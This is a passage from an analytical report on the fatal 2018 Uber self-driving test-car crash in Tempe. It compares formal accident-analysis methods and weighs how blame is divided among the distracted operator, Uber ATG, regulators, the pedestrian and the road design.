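The explanations call for different remedies. A company can fill a gap in its organisation by creating a safety department, and it can correct incentives by changing what it pays for. Neither step will do much if the leaders do not care about safety. Uber ATG made both changes within months of each other and kept most of its senior managers, so its later record cannot show which change mattered more.

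The idea of "culture" is most useful here when it leads us to look for particular missing controls, such as a manager who can ground the fleet or a way for operators' complaints to reach that manager. An outsider can check whether a company has these. The NTSB seems to have taken a similar view, because it asked Uber ATG to complete a management system with four named parts and did not ask it to improve its culture.

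## How do formal accident-analysis methods explain the crash?

The missing controls in the car, at Uber ATG and in government depended on one another, which is hard to see from a list of causes. Several safety researchers have worked out the connections using formal methods, which give the analyst a fixed set of questions and a standard way to chart the answers. One of these methods is CAST, which is based on Leveson's STAMP model.

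### The steps of CAST

Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a guide for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, describes four steps:

1. Set out the levels of the system, from the machinery up to government.
2. Identify the accident, the hazards and the flaws in control.
3. Draw the control structure, and specify which control actions were unsafe and how they could have come about.
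4. Suggest remedies.

The finished analysis examines the control structure as a whole and studies the key people in it more closely. Stanton sorts the flaws much as Leveson does, into unenforced constraints, badly executed commands and missing feedback. The first group includes cases in which two controllers did not coordinate.

The following application to Tempe is original to this report and is based on the NTSB's final report and the other evidence discussed above. It first defines the loss, the hazard and the constraints, then examines the controllers.

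The loss is Elaine Herzberg's death. The hazard is that the car is heading towards a person who is in its path or about to enter it, and no controller is acting to avoid her. By this definition, the hazard began at least 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg entered the next lane, so the analysis has to explain the wrong predictions and where the operator was looking. If the hazard were instead that the car can no longer stop in time, it would have begun about 2 seconds before impact, and the analysis would be mostly about brakes.

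Four safety constraints follow from this hazard:

- The ADS or the operator must start to brake or steer while there is still room to avoid the person.
- Whenever the ADS is unable to brake hard, or designed not to, an attentive operator must be ready to do so.
- Uber ATG must know whether its operators are attentive, and stop testing if they are not.
- Government must not allow tests on public roads until the developer has shown how it will meet the other three constraints.

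The brakes and steering are at the bottom of the control structure, and they worked properly that night. Both the ADS and the operator could command them. Volvo's City Safety would have been a third controller if Uber ATG had not switched it off. Supervisors in Tempe oversaw the operators, and Uber ATG's management decided on the software, staffing and routes. Arizona and NHTSA were above the company, but NHTSA did not direct Arizona. Stanton considers this kind of arrangement a difficulty for STAMP, which assumes a hierarchy that real organisations do not always form.

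| Controller | Responsibility | Inadequate action | Missing feedback | Mistaken process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Avoid people in or near the car's path | Predicted the wrong path, then withheld braking for a second | Whether the operator was watching the road | Herzberg was stationary or moving along a lane |
| Operator | Watch the road and the ADS, and take over in an emergency | Looked at a phone and braked only after the impact | An alert when the ADS detected an emergency | The ADS would cope without her |
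| Supervisors | Make sure that operators watched the road | Checked recordings mainly after a complaint | Regular reviews of recordings, or reports from a second person in the car | An operator nobody had complained about was attentive |
| Uber ATG's management | Decide whether the tests were safe enough to run | Removed several protections without assessing the combined effect | Independent safety assessments and a reliable channel for employees' concerns | An attentive operator would make up for the limits of the ADS |
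| Arizona | Oversee tests on the state's roads | Required no application or safety plan if an operator was aboard | Evidence of how developers supervised their operators | A person in the driver's seat was a sufficient safeguard |
| NHTSA | Set vehicle safety standards and guide developers | Left safety self-assessments voluntary and did not evaluate them | A self-assessment from Uber ATG, which filed none until after the crash | Developers would volunteer what mattered |

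The last column is the least certain because only the ADS's predicted paths come from the log. The other entries are inferences from what people and organisations did. The operator may have known that the ADS could fail and taken the risk anyway. Arizona's officials may have doubted that an operator was enough and still wanted the industry's business. In either case, better information alone would not have changed the decision.

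### Two safeguards that relied on each other

The first two rows of the table are related. The one-second wait and the limits on the ADS's braking were reasonable only if the operator was watching the road, but the ADS did not monitor her attention or alert her when the wait began.

The operator acted as if the automated driving system would handle whatever was on the road. As far as she could tell, it had done so on her earlier runs, and she had no indication that it was now in a situation it was designed to leave to her.

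The car therefore appeared to have two safeguards, but either one could safely do nothing only while the other was working, and neither received any sign of whether the other was working. Adding a third safeguard that relied on the others in the same way would not help much.

An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late to save Herzberg. But if the ADS had received data on where the operator was looking, Uber ATG could have programmed it to slow down whenever she looked away, long before anyone was in the road.

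Two departments of Uber ATG seem to have relied on each other. In the autumn of 2017 the company cut the crew of each car to one person, which made safety depend more on the software. Within weeks, its engineers decided to suppress emergency manoeuvres by the software, which made safety depend more on the remaining operator. The record does not show whether the people who made either decision considered the other.

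This interpretation of the crash is this report's own, but Stanton came close to it using EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which charts networks of tasks, information and participants. Stanton found that the vehicle neither monitored the operator's alertness nor warned her when she needed to take over, and that she did not adequately monitor the vehicle. Both sides lacked information, but the reliance was not otherwise mutual, because the operator had instructions to watch the ADS and Uber ATG had not designed the ADS to watch her.

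### Eight methods applied to one crash

Britain has official bodies that investigate air, sea and rail accidents, but it had none for roads, where about 1,700 people die each year. In 2018 the government gave the RAC Foundation £480,000 to try out new ways of investigating road crashes. The foundation commissioned Neville Stanton, a human-factors engineer at the University of Southampton, to recommend a method, and he compared eight by applying each to the Tempe crash. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a research paper by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, discusses the comparison in more depth.

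The eight include all four methods that *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (2019) lists as widely used systems approaches: AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP-CAST and FRAM. Fault trees, bow-ties and STEP are older and follow chains of events. The last two columns of the table show how many levels each method covers, from equipment to government, and how many of seven principles drawn from Rasmussen's work it can represent. Two of these principles are that accidents involve many people besides the driver and that safety can erode over time.

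| Method | How it works | Main result for Tempe | Levels (of 6) | Principles (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Charts decisions, actions and events at each level and links them with arrows | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards down to the phone | 6 | 6 |
| STAMP-CAST | Looks for inadequate control and feedback in a hierarchy | Failures at every level, mainly of control | 6 | 5 |
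| EAST | Charts networks of tasks, information and participants | Problems with 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information and 5 of 19 participants | 5 | 5 |
| Fault tree | Works back from the accident through events that had to combine | Pedestrian crossed, braking system was off, driver acted too late | 4 | 5 |
| HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme) | Sorts failures into fixed categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences | An overloaded driver, and a company that did not identify risky behaviour | 4 | 5 |
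| STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) | Plots what each participant did on a timeline | The sequence from the car's departure to the emergency call | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Looks for ordinary variations in performance that combine badly | 7 of 13 functions did not work as safe operation required | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-tie | Puts one hazardous event between its causes and consequences, with barriers on both sides | No barrier prevented the "failure to detect pedestrian" | 3 | 4 |

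To build the AcciMap, Stanton identified 19 people, organisations and objects that could have influenced the crash, then charted what each had done or failed to do. The lack of technical standards for automated vehicles and the competition to release the first fully autonomous one are near the top. The levels below them include California's decision to revoke Uber's registrations, the Arizona governor's encouragement, the eight-hour shifts with one driver and the decision to disable City Safety. The bottom levels contain the last few seconds before the crash, along with the paved path on the median and its small signs.

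Stanton's 21 possible remedies cover every level of the system. They include test permits, fencing off medians that look like crossings, and a rule that drivers put their phones in the glovebox. Stanton also suggested having two drivers, each with a set of controls, who regularly swap tasks. Uber ATG had already gone back to two people per car.

The STAMP-CAST analysis identifies many of the same problems but assigns each to a controller. At the highest level, Volvo allowed Uber to disable City Safety, and no international standard existed for safe vehicle automation. The federal and state governments had no rules for assessing the risks of automated-vehicle tests. Uber's training and procedures did not prevent drivers from using phones or engineers from disabling City Safety. The city had built a median that looked like a crossing. In the car, the driver received no warning.

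Stanton concluded that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback, but every row of the author's table includes some missing feedback. The NTSB's later evidence partly explains the difference, because it showed how little Uber ATG knew about its operators' attention. The analysts also made different choices about what to include. Stanton's chart includes the absence of a Society of Automotive Engineers standard, a failure of control, and the author's omits it.

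### Why Stanton preferred AcciMap

Three human-factors experts, Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, rated the methods. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered all six levels, and the experts found AcciMap easier to use, quicker to apply and simpler to interpret. They rated STAMP-CAST low for ease of use and high for complexity, time required and dependence on specialists, but it has a built-in classification of flaws, which AcciMap lacks.

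The preference for AcciMap is reasonable for a national body that would have to train many investigators and combine their results. With a shared list of categories, that body could count how often each kind of factor appeared across hundreds of crashes. These are weaker reasons for using AcciMap to redesign a single test programme. A developer could spend the extra time that CAST requires, and would benefit from knowing which controller lacked which information.

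The ratings are open to question. The seven principles come from Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and Stanton concedes that AcciMap's good score on them is perhaps no surprise. The experts were also judging their own analyses. However, Stanton had helped develop EAST and did not recommend it, so the result does not look like simple loyalty to a favourite method.

None of the methods covered all seven principles. AcciMap missed only one, the gradual drift from safe to unsafe operation, because its chart does not show change over time. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding diagrams of feedback loops, which Leveson has used in some applications of STAMP. For the Tempe crash, such a diagram could show how apparent success led Uber to put fewer people in each car, which left the company with less information about whether the success was real.

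### The limits of the early record

Stanton's guide appeared in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Stanton used the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, and some of the details turned out to be wrong. The guide describes the street as unlit, although it had street lighting. It says Uber disabled City Safety to avoid an erratic ride, but the NTSB's final report attributes this to technical conflicts with the ADS. It also says the ADS requested Volvo's emergency braking and got no response. The ADS could brake the car itself, but its design withheld that braking.

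These errors affect the remedies. Stanton recommended leaving the built-in safety systems intact, but Uber ATG would have had to resolve those conflicts before it could leave City Safety on. Better lighting, another proposed remedy, also seems less urgent because the street was already lit.

Stanton expected some facts about the crash to change but argued that this was unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. That is fair for most of the ratings, since the time needed to learn a method, for example, doesn't depend on the lighting at the crash. But an explanation of a particular crash is only as accurate as its evidence, and a well-organised chart can make weak evidence look stronger.

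The fault tree has a more basic problem, which is that it treats every cause as necessary. Fault trees join events with AND gates, where every input is necessary, and OR gates, where one is enough. Because the crash had already happened, Stanton used only AND gates. Taken literally, this means that removing any one of the tree's ten basic events would have prevented the crash. One of these events is the driver's duty to monitor Uber's display, yet the operator had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. Another is the length of the shift. Both may have contributed, but the record doesn't show that either was necessary. The tree also omits the misclassification of Herzberg, which the AcciMap and the STAMP-CAST chart both include.

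In the bow-tie, the central event is a failure to detect the pedestrian. This describes the distracted operator better than the software, which detected Herzberg but misjudged what she was and where she was going.

Analysts using HFACS must choose between fixed categories. The method divides rule-breaking into routine and exceptional violations, and Stanton classed the operator's alleged streaming as routine. That may be right, but the NTSB's report does not establish what she did on earlier trips. Fixed categories help different analysts produce comparable results, but they can also lead an analyst to answer a question that the evidence leaves open.

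### Macrae's five sources of risk

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) used much better evidence. Macrae studied 48 documents on the crash: 18 from the NTSB investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled the relevant factors in each document, grouped similar ones and compared the groups with existing theories of accidents. He identified 24 patterns of failure and sorted them under five headings, whose initials give the SOTEC framework its name.

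| Source of risk | Where it lies | Evidence from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | In the way parts of the system depend on one another | Misclassification prevented a correct prediction, which ruled out early braking; new software could go onto public roads with few checks |
| Organisational | In supervision, expertise and rules | Uber ATG had no safety management system and did not routinely monitor its operators; government oversight was weak |
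| Technological | In what the machine can and cannot do | The ADS lost an object's history when its label changed; its emergency braking was limited; Volvo's was off |
| Epistemic | In what an organisation knows and fails to find out | Some near misses reportedly waited days for review; Uber disbanded a team of operators who tested the cars in difficult situations |
| Cultural | In shared values and assumptions | Managers reportedly pressed for more autonomous miles; staff had no authority to stop the tests |

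The epistemic heading adds the most to the other analyses. Uber ATG was testing the cars to learn, so failing to learn from the tests undermined their purpose. According to press reports that Macrae cites, the company gave simulation low priority and paid the engineers working on it less than their colleagues.

Macrae concludes that a developer should test only as much as it can learn from. If the cars produce more surprising incidents than staff can review, adding cars increases the risk without adding much knowledge. Before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, had made a similar point in an email warning Uber ATG's leaders: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

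Macrae also describes how the patterns reinforced one another. In 2016 Uber's then chief executive called self-driving cars an existential matter for the company, and Uber ATG reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. This pressure encouraged managers to value miles driven, which reportedly contributed to the decision to put one operator in each car. The company also built its test programme on the belief that people could stay vigilant for long periods, and it had too little safety expertise for anyone to challenge that belief.

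NTSB documents support most of Macrae's structural, organisational and technological findings. The epistemic and cultural findings depend more on journalists' anonymous sources, and Macrae marks many of them as reported rather than established. The suggestion that Uber ATG introduced action suppression for passengers' comfort is especially uncertain, because the engineers gave a safety reason in their email.

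Some facts appear under several headings. Macrae treats the one-second delay as a structural problem because it let the danger grow, and as a technological one because it smoothed the car's responses. Macrae classes the lack of an alert during that second as an organisational problem. This is a sensible way to examine one design decision from several sides, but the number of patterns under a heading therefore does not measure how much that heading contributed to the crash.

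Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet. At her pace that would have taken about 0.4 seconds, so a small delay to the car might have saved her. But by the author's calculation, if the ADS had started braking immediately, within its limits, instead of waiting one second, the car would have reached her only about 0.1 seconds later. The wrong predictions used up several seconds and increased the danger far more than the one-second wait did.

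Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from a single crash. The headings are broad enough to fit many failures, and Macrae gives examples from medicine and finance. To test whether the 24 patterns help predict accidents, researchers would have to look for them in companies both with and without accidents.

### A checklist of management failures

*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), a paper for the International Council on Systems Engineering, applies the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) to the crash. MORT, which dates from the 1970s, is a checklist in the form of a large fault tree. It treats an accident as a harmful flow of energy that reaches a vulnerable person because the barriers between them are inadequate. The analyst works through the branches and judges whether each barrier or management process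 was "less than adequate".

In Tempe, the moving car carried the energy, and Appicharla lists eight inadequate barriers. They range from federal policy and vehicle standards, through Arizona's oversight and Uber ATG's engineering processes, to the training and monitoring of operators and road users. Appicharla also criticises the lack of a concept of operations, a document describing how an organisation's people and technology will work together to achieve its aims. A good one could have exposed how the ADS and the operator relied on each other, because its writers would have had to state which of them would brake in each kind of emergency.

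Appicharla combines MORT with psychological research on biased judgement and with James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when gaps in several layers of defence line up. The paper's main conclusion is that biases contributed at every level. It finds, for example, that people underestimated the risk because they stayed too close to an initial estimate, and that policymakers overlooked hazards that did not come readily to mind.

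The evidence for these biases is thin because Appicharla infers them from decisions that turned out badly, without records of how the people involved reasoned. For example, Appicharla attributes the silence of Uber's outside reviewers on machine learning to a bias towards omission, but a simpler explanation is that Uber had hired them to review its safety culture. Appicharla warns that hindsight can distort accident analysis, and this part of the paper is an example.

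Appicharla correctly notes that the NTSB did not explain why the classification kept changing, or whether gaps in the training data were responsible. The paper also concludes that the NTSB's recommendations do not address risks in the wider sociotechnical system, but this is hard to accept because the NTSB directed all six to organisations.

### Where the analyses agree and differ

The table shows which of eight factors each of six analyses includes. The first four are Stanton's, and the comparison is the author's.

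| Factor | Fault tree | HFACS | STAMP-CAST | AcciMap | Macrae | Appicharla (MORT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's use of a phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misclassification of Herzberg | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak government oversight | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading median or signs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
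| Commercial pressure | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lost tracking history | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Psychological biases of decision-makers | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

All six analyses include the phone and the disabled braking system, which were also the best-known facts about the crash. The four that cover government find that oversight was weak. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an analyst who fills in a chart with a row for regulators will nearly always find something they could have done better. The method itself makes "failures at every level" a likely result. Agreement would mean more if the same methods sometimes found that a level was not at fault.

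The analyses differ for several reasons. Stanton could not include the lost tracking history because the NTSB had not yet published it. Appicharla, writing in 2024, could have included it but concentrated on biases and engineering standards. Macrae was interested in autonomous systems in general and had less reason to discuss brick paving. Only the absence of government from the fault tree and HFACS reflects the usual scope of the methods, and some analysts have since added government to HFACS.

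### How far do the results depend on the analyst?

Different analysts who apply a reliable method to the same evidence should reach similar results. Stanton and colleagues regard reliability and validity as arguably the most important criteria for a method, but admit that most of the eight methods have little or no evidence of either. The experts rated the evidence as high for fault trees and medium for AcciMap and HFACS, and gave no rating for STAMP-CAST. The analyst currently has discretion over the choice of participants in an AcciMap.

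Stanton's eight analyses of the Tempe crash used the same facts, so they help show how the choice of method affects the result. They cannot show how much another team's AcciMap would have differed. The two applications of CAST, Stanton's and the author's, differ in emphasis, but they also used different evidence.

Experiments help somewhat, though the best available one concerns preventing accidents. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) with fault trees and FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis). STPA applies STAMP to a system before anything has gone wrong. In FMEA, the analyst considers how each component could fail and what would follow.

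The participants were 21 engineering and computing students in Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. The researchers divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. After two hours of training, a group had two hours to identify safety requirements for the software and agree on a common list.

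| Technique | Average share of requirements | Average share of types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and the widest range, but took the longest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report statistically significant differences in effectiveness and time. The extra time seems to have been worthwhile, since the groups took about a third longer with STPA than with fault trees and listed nearly twice as many requirements. The students did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use.

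Two features of the scoring weaken this result. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which normally means the share of all correct answers that someone found. But the three averages add to 100 percent, so the measure appears to be each technique's share of everything the groups wrote down. A group could raise its technique's score by listing more requirements, whether or not they mattered. The second measure, the range of types, used categories taken partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws. STPA directs its users towards such flaws, so it had an advantage.

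The experiment also compared only nine lists, each written by a group of beginners. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a case study in which Leveson and others found that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the industry's standard process had missed. But Leveson developed STPA, so the comparison was not independent.

Neither study tested CAST or any other method of explaining past accidents. To compare such methods, researchers could give teams the NTSB's evidence on Tempe without its conclusions, assign several teams to each method, and have outside experts judge the resulting lists of causes and remedies without knowing which method produced them. With only one team per method, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it.

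## Was the operator's distraction the cause?

The operator's distraction was a cause of the crash, since Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road. Whether it was *the* cause is disputed, partly because people use that word to ask what explains the crash, what would prevent the next one, or who deserves blame. These questions can have different answers. If a child runs into the road after a ball, that helps explain a collision, but the child deserves little blame, and a speed bump may do more than a scolding to prevent another.

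### The case for putting her first

The operator broke Uber ATG's rule against using a phone in a moving test car. Arizona law, as the NTSB notes, also forbids watching images on a display while driving. Uber ATG had put her in the car to catch the software's mistakes, and an attentive operator would likely have had time to do so.

She did not even need to stop the car. By the police calculation, Herzberg was only 2.1 feet, or about 0.4 seconds, from being clear of the car. Suppose an operator noticed her as the car left the curve, 243 feet away, and took one second to react. At 65.7 feet per second, the car would then have been 177.3 feet away, and would have had to take 3.3 seconds to cover that distance instead of 2.9. By the author's calculation, the deceleration *a* that this requires is:

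177.3 = (65.7 × 3.3) − ½ × a × 3.3², so a ≈ 7.3 ft/s², or 0.23 g

That is about a quarter of the braking the car was capable of. Assuming Herzberg kept walking at the same speed, the car would have missed her very narrowly, so even a mild response could have been enough.

Brad Templeton, who has consulted for Uber's competitor Waymo, defends the NTSB's ruling on other grounds. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019), he argues that every test car has flaws that would lead to a crash under a negligent safety driver, so blaming those flaws would mean blaming this whole way of testing. One reader accepted that implication and replied that it was plainly negligent to drive at 45 mph with software that could not predict pedestrians' movements at that speed.

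Templeton's argument is a good reason not to list the software first, but a weaker reason to put the operator above the company. If testing is acceptable only with an attentive person in the driver's seat, then Uber ATG's duty to make sure the operator was attentive was as basic as the operator's duty to pay attention.

### The case against

The systems argument starts from the fact that inattention was foreseeable. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber ATG had already caught 18 operators using phones. A safeguard that depends on operators never looking away will eventually fail, and it will fail sooner in a larger test programme.

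Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators are inattentive 5 percent of the time, and that ten situations arise in which only the operator can prevent a serious crash. If the lapses are independent of one another, the chance that operators catch all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This leaves a 40 percent chance of at least one crash. With 50 such situations, the chance rises to 92 percent. Firing the operator who happened to be driving would not change the odds for the rest of the fleet.

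The argument shows that Uber ATG should have expected some operator to fail, but not that this operator couldn't help it. The 5 percent figure is a guess at how often a conscientious person's mind wanders, and she was looking down for 34 percent of the drive. An operator is still responsible for avoidable inattention, even if the company should have expected it.

The NTSB's ranking of causes looks less firm in light of its own findings. It found that Uber ATG's inadequate safety culture created conditions that contributed to the operator's extended distraction. If so, the company's failings helped produce the lapse that the NTSB listed first in its statement of probable cause, so "contributing" cannot simply mean "less important". The NTSB seems to have ordered the causes by how close they were to the impact.

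The NTSB had also cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of two earlier crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. Those drivers were using partial automation in production cars. The Tempe driver was working for Uber, which chose how many people sat in the car and owned a camera pointed at her face. Naming the driver first as a cause therefore leaves out more in Tempe than in the other two crashes.

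### The board meeting and Landsberg's statement

According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt opened the board's meeting of 19 November 2019 by calling the inappropriate actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", the ineffective safety culture. The board then gave as the probable cause something he had just called a symptom. The two statements are consistent only if "probable cause" means the last failure before the crash and not the most important one.

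Most of the remarks in Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* concern prevention. Sumwalt told other developers that Uber was now working on a safety management system and asked whether they were too, adding, "You do not have to have the crash first." Board member Jennifer Homendy complained that the federal government had issued no safety standards and that many states with rules had not made them robust.

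Readers interpreted the NTSB's report differently. The National Association of City Transportation Officials, in *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S*, praised the agency for focusing on systemic causes. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2023), reported that the NTSB had found the operator's failure to monitor the road to be the main cause.

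Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg tried to hold both views. He voted with the board and six days later filed a concurring statement, which the NTSB printed with the report. He began by rejecting the word "accident", which he reserves for events that nobody can foresee. He called this crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He criticised Uber ATG for installing cameras but not checking what they recorded, and NHTSA for leaving safety to what companies were willing to do and what states wanted.

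Landsberg was just as direct about individuals. The operator knew the rules prohibited phones. Herzberg crossed a divided highway in the dark, away from a crosswalk, and Landsberg thought she was probably impaired. He anticipated the charge of victim-blaming and answered that everyone has some responsibility for intentional acts that affect their own safety.

These positions are compatible, because a company can foresee that some people will behave badly and those people can still be responsible when they do. But Landsberg's statistics support the case against Uber ATG more than he acknowledges. He cites an NTSB study in which nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happened in darkness and over 70 percent between intersections. If most pedestrians who are killed die in circumstances roughly like Herzberg's, a developer testing at night should plan for them. He also notes that driver error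 is a factor in more than 90 percent of crashes. That percentage measures how often drivers made mistakes, not how often a better road, car or employer would have made those mistakes harmless.

### The prosecutions and the settlement

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. A settlement ends a claim without a ruling on liability, so it does not establish what Uber owed the family or why.

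The criminal case took more than five years. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the file to another county for a charging decision. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) explained this transfer, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the Uber corporation (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), and recommended that the police investigate the operator further (Insurance Journal, *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash*, 2019).

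Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Phoenix television station ABC15. By the time of her plea, the case was back with the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which had earlier stepped aside because of its ties to Uber.

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday describes the offence as an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put her in the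 car without a second employee, and he asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

Her lawyers also gave a new account of the phones, saying that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her right knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. This conflicts with what she had told NTSB investigators about where the phones were and what she was looking at, which makes it hard to rely on either account. If the later account is true, she was still using a phone in a moving car. But Uber would deserve more of the blame for an operator who was reading work messages while supervising a test car, and the NTSB's reference to her "personal cell phone" would be wrong.

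Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to choose between these accounts or decide to what extent a person is "driving" a car whose software does the steering and braking.

### Was she a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

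The distribution of penalties in Tempe fits the idea well. Several organisations contributed to Herzberg's death, but the only person convicted was Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, who had not written the software, disabled Volvo's braking or decided to send operators out alone.

The operator had too much control to be a good example of a person blamed for what she could not control. The steering and brakes worked, she could have overridden the ADS at any moment, and she could have prevented the death by watching the road. She had little control in the last second, after she looked up, but that was because she had been looking down for the five seconds before.

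An operator who had been trying to do the job would be a better example of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez. She might have seen Herzberg on leaving the curve, waited for the ADS to respond because Uber ATG wanted intervention only when a collision was imminent, and then braked half a second too late. She would have followed her instructions and still been the nearest human to the crash. The job itself therefore exposed whoever held it to blame, although Vasquez's conduct gave people a better reason than usual to blame her.

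The protection Elish describes was also only partial. Uber escaped prosecution, but Arizona suspended the company's tests, and the NTSB publicly attributed three contributing factors to Uber.

Blaming Vasquez does not require blaming Uber less, although arguments about the case often treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided between them. She chose to have a show playing while she supervised a two-tonne car. Uber ATG's managers knew that operators broke the phone rule, yet the managers rarely checked. Each would be at fault even if the other had behaved perfectly. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, partly because one person's act is much easier to prove than a company's neglect. The taskforce that DeArman proposed for Arizona would also spell out in advance what companies like Uber owe the community, which would make neglect easier to identify.

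### What punishing her could prevent

A conviction may deter other operators from using phones, but the threat of dismissal had not deterred the 18 whom Uber ATG caught. A prosecution that ends five years after the crash is also slow to influence operators, and it has little effect on those whose attention drifts without any decision to break a rule.

A second person in the car and live monitoring of the operator's gaze would each have addressed both kinds of inattention. Templeton now thinks that computer monitoring of one trained driver is probably enough. He cites the safety record of untrained Tesla owners who use Autopilot alone, which he considers adequate. That comparison is loose because a prototype may make mistakes that a production system does not.

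The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a later web page on the case, goes further, stating that a safety management system would have addressed all the issues that made the testing risky. This is too confident, because people who follow such a system can still overlook a hazard or choose a poor remedy. The agency closed its recommendation for such a system in April 2024, more than three years after Uber had sold the division.

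### The pedestrian and the median

Kevin Biesty, a deputy director at the Arizona Department of Transportation, described the crash to the Phoenix radio station KJZZ (2019) as "two road users that were not using the system as it was designed". The NTSB soon listed his department among the contributing factors. The remark is accurate about both women, but it presupposes that the design was sound.

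Herzberg's crossing helps explain the crash. The NTSB found that the car's headlights would have been visible to her from 350 feet away, yet the video shows her looking towards the car only about a second before impact. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. Investigators could not tell whether she failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake for her, and they found only that her behaviour was "possibly" due to drugs. The statement of probable cause is less careful and refers simply to "the impaired pedestrian's crossing".

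The pedestrian's impairment does not explain the failures inside the car. The system would presumably have given the same changing labels to a sober person wheeling a bicycle along the same path at the same speed, and the operator would still have been looking down. But a sober person might have stopped or hurried, and with a margin of 2.1 feet, that could have been enough to avoid the collision.

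Arizona law required Herzberg to use a crosswalk there and to yield to vehicles. It also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway, so her violation did not cancel the driver's duty. If she expected the car to slow down, that assumption was risky but ordinary. She could not have known that the car's software would not predict her path and that the driver was not looking.

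The median was misleading to pedestrians. It had four signs against crossing, but the two on the side where Herzberg stepped into the road faced the traffic lanes, so from the median she would have seen their backs. She may have passed the other two earlier, but investigators could not establish how she had reached the median. The brick path in front of her led to the kerb, and no walkway connected it to the nearest crosswalk.

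The NTSB describes all this but does not list the median among the causes or make a recommendation to the city. By then Tempe had removed the bricks and made the signs double-sided. Those changes should discourage people from crossing at that spot, where records showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. They don't affect the many other places where people cross between intersections. Thad Miller of Arizona State University told KJZZ that changes to asphalt and paint could make roads safer immediately, without waiting 10 or 20 years for automated cars. Such changes would also protect pedestrians from ordinary drivers, but a company testing an unfinished system has to cope with existing roads and pedestrians.

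## Did a machine-learning component fail, or the controls around it?

Both failed. The software never labelled Herzberg correctly, and Uber ATG had very few safeguards for people the software mislabelled. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about which failure better explains her death, and so about what a developer should fix first. On the component reading, developers should start by improving the perception software, whereas on the systems reading they should assume that perception will sometimes fail and prevent those failures from killing anyone.

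### The component reading

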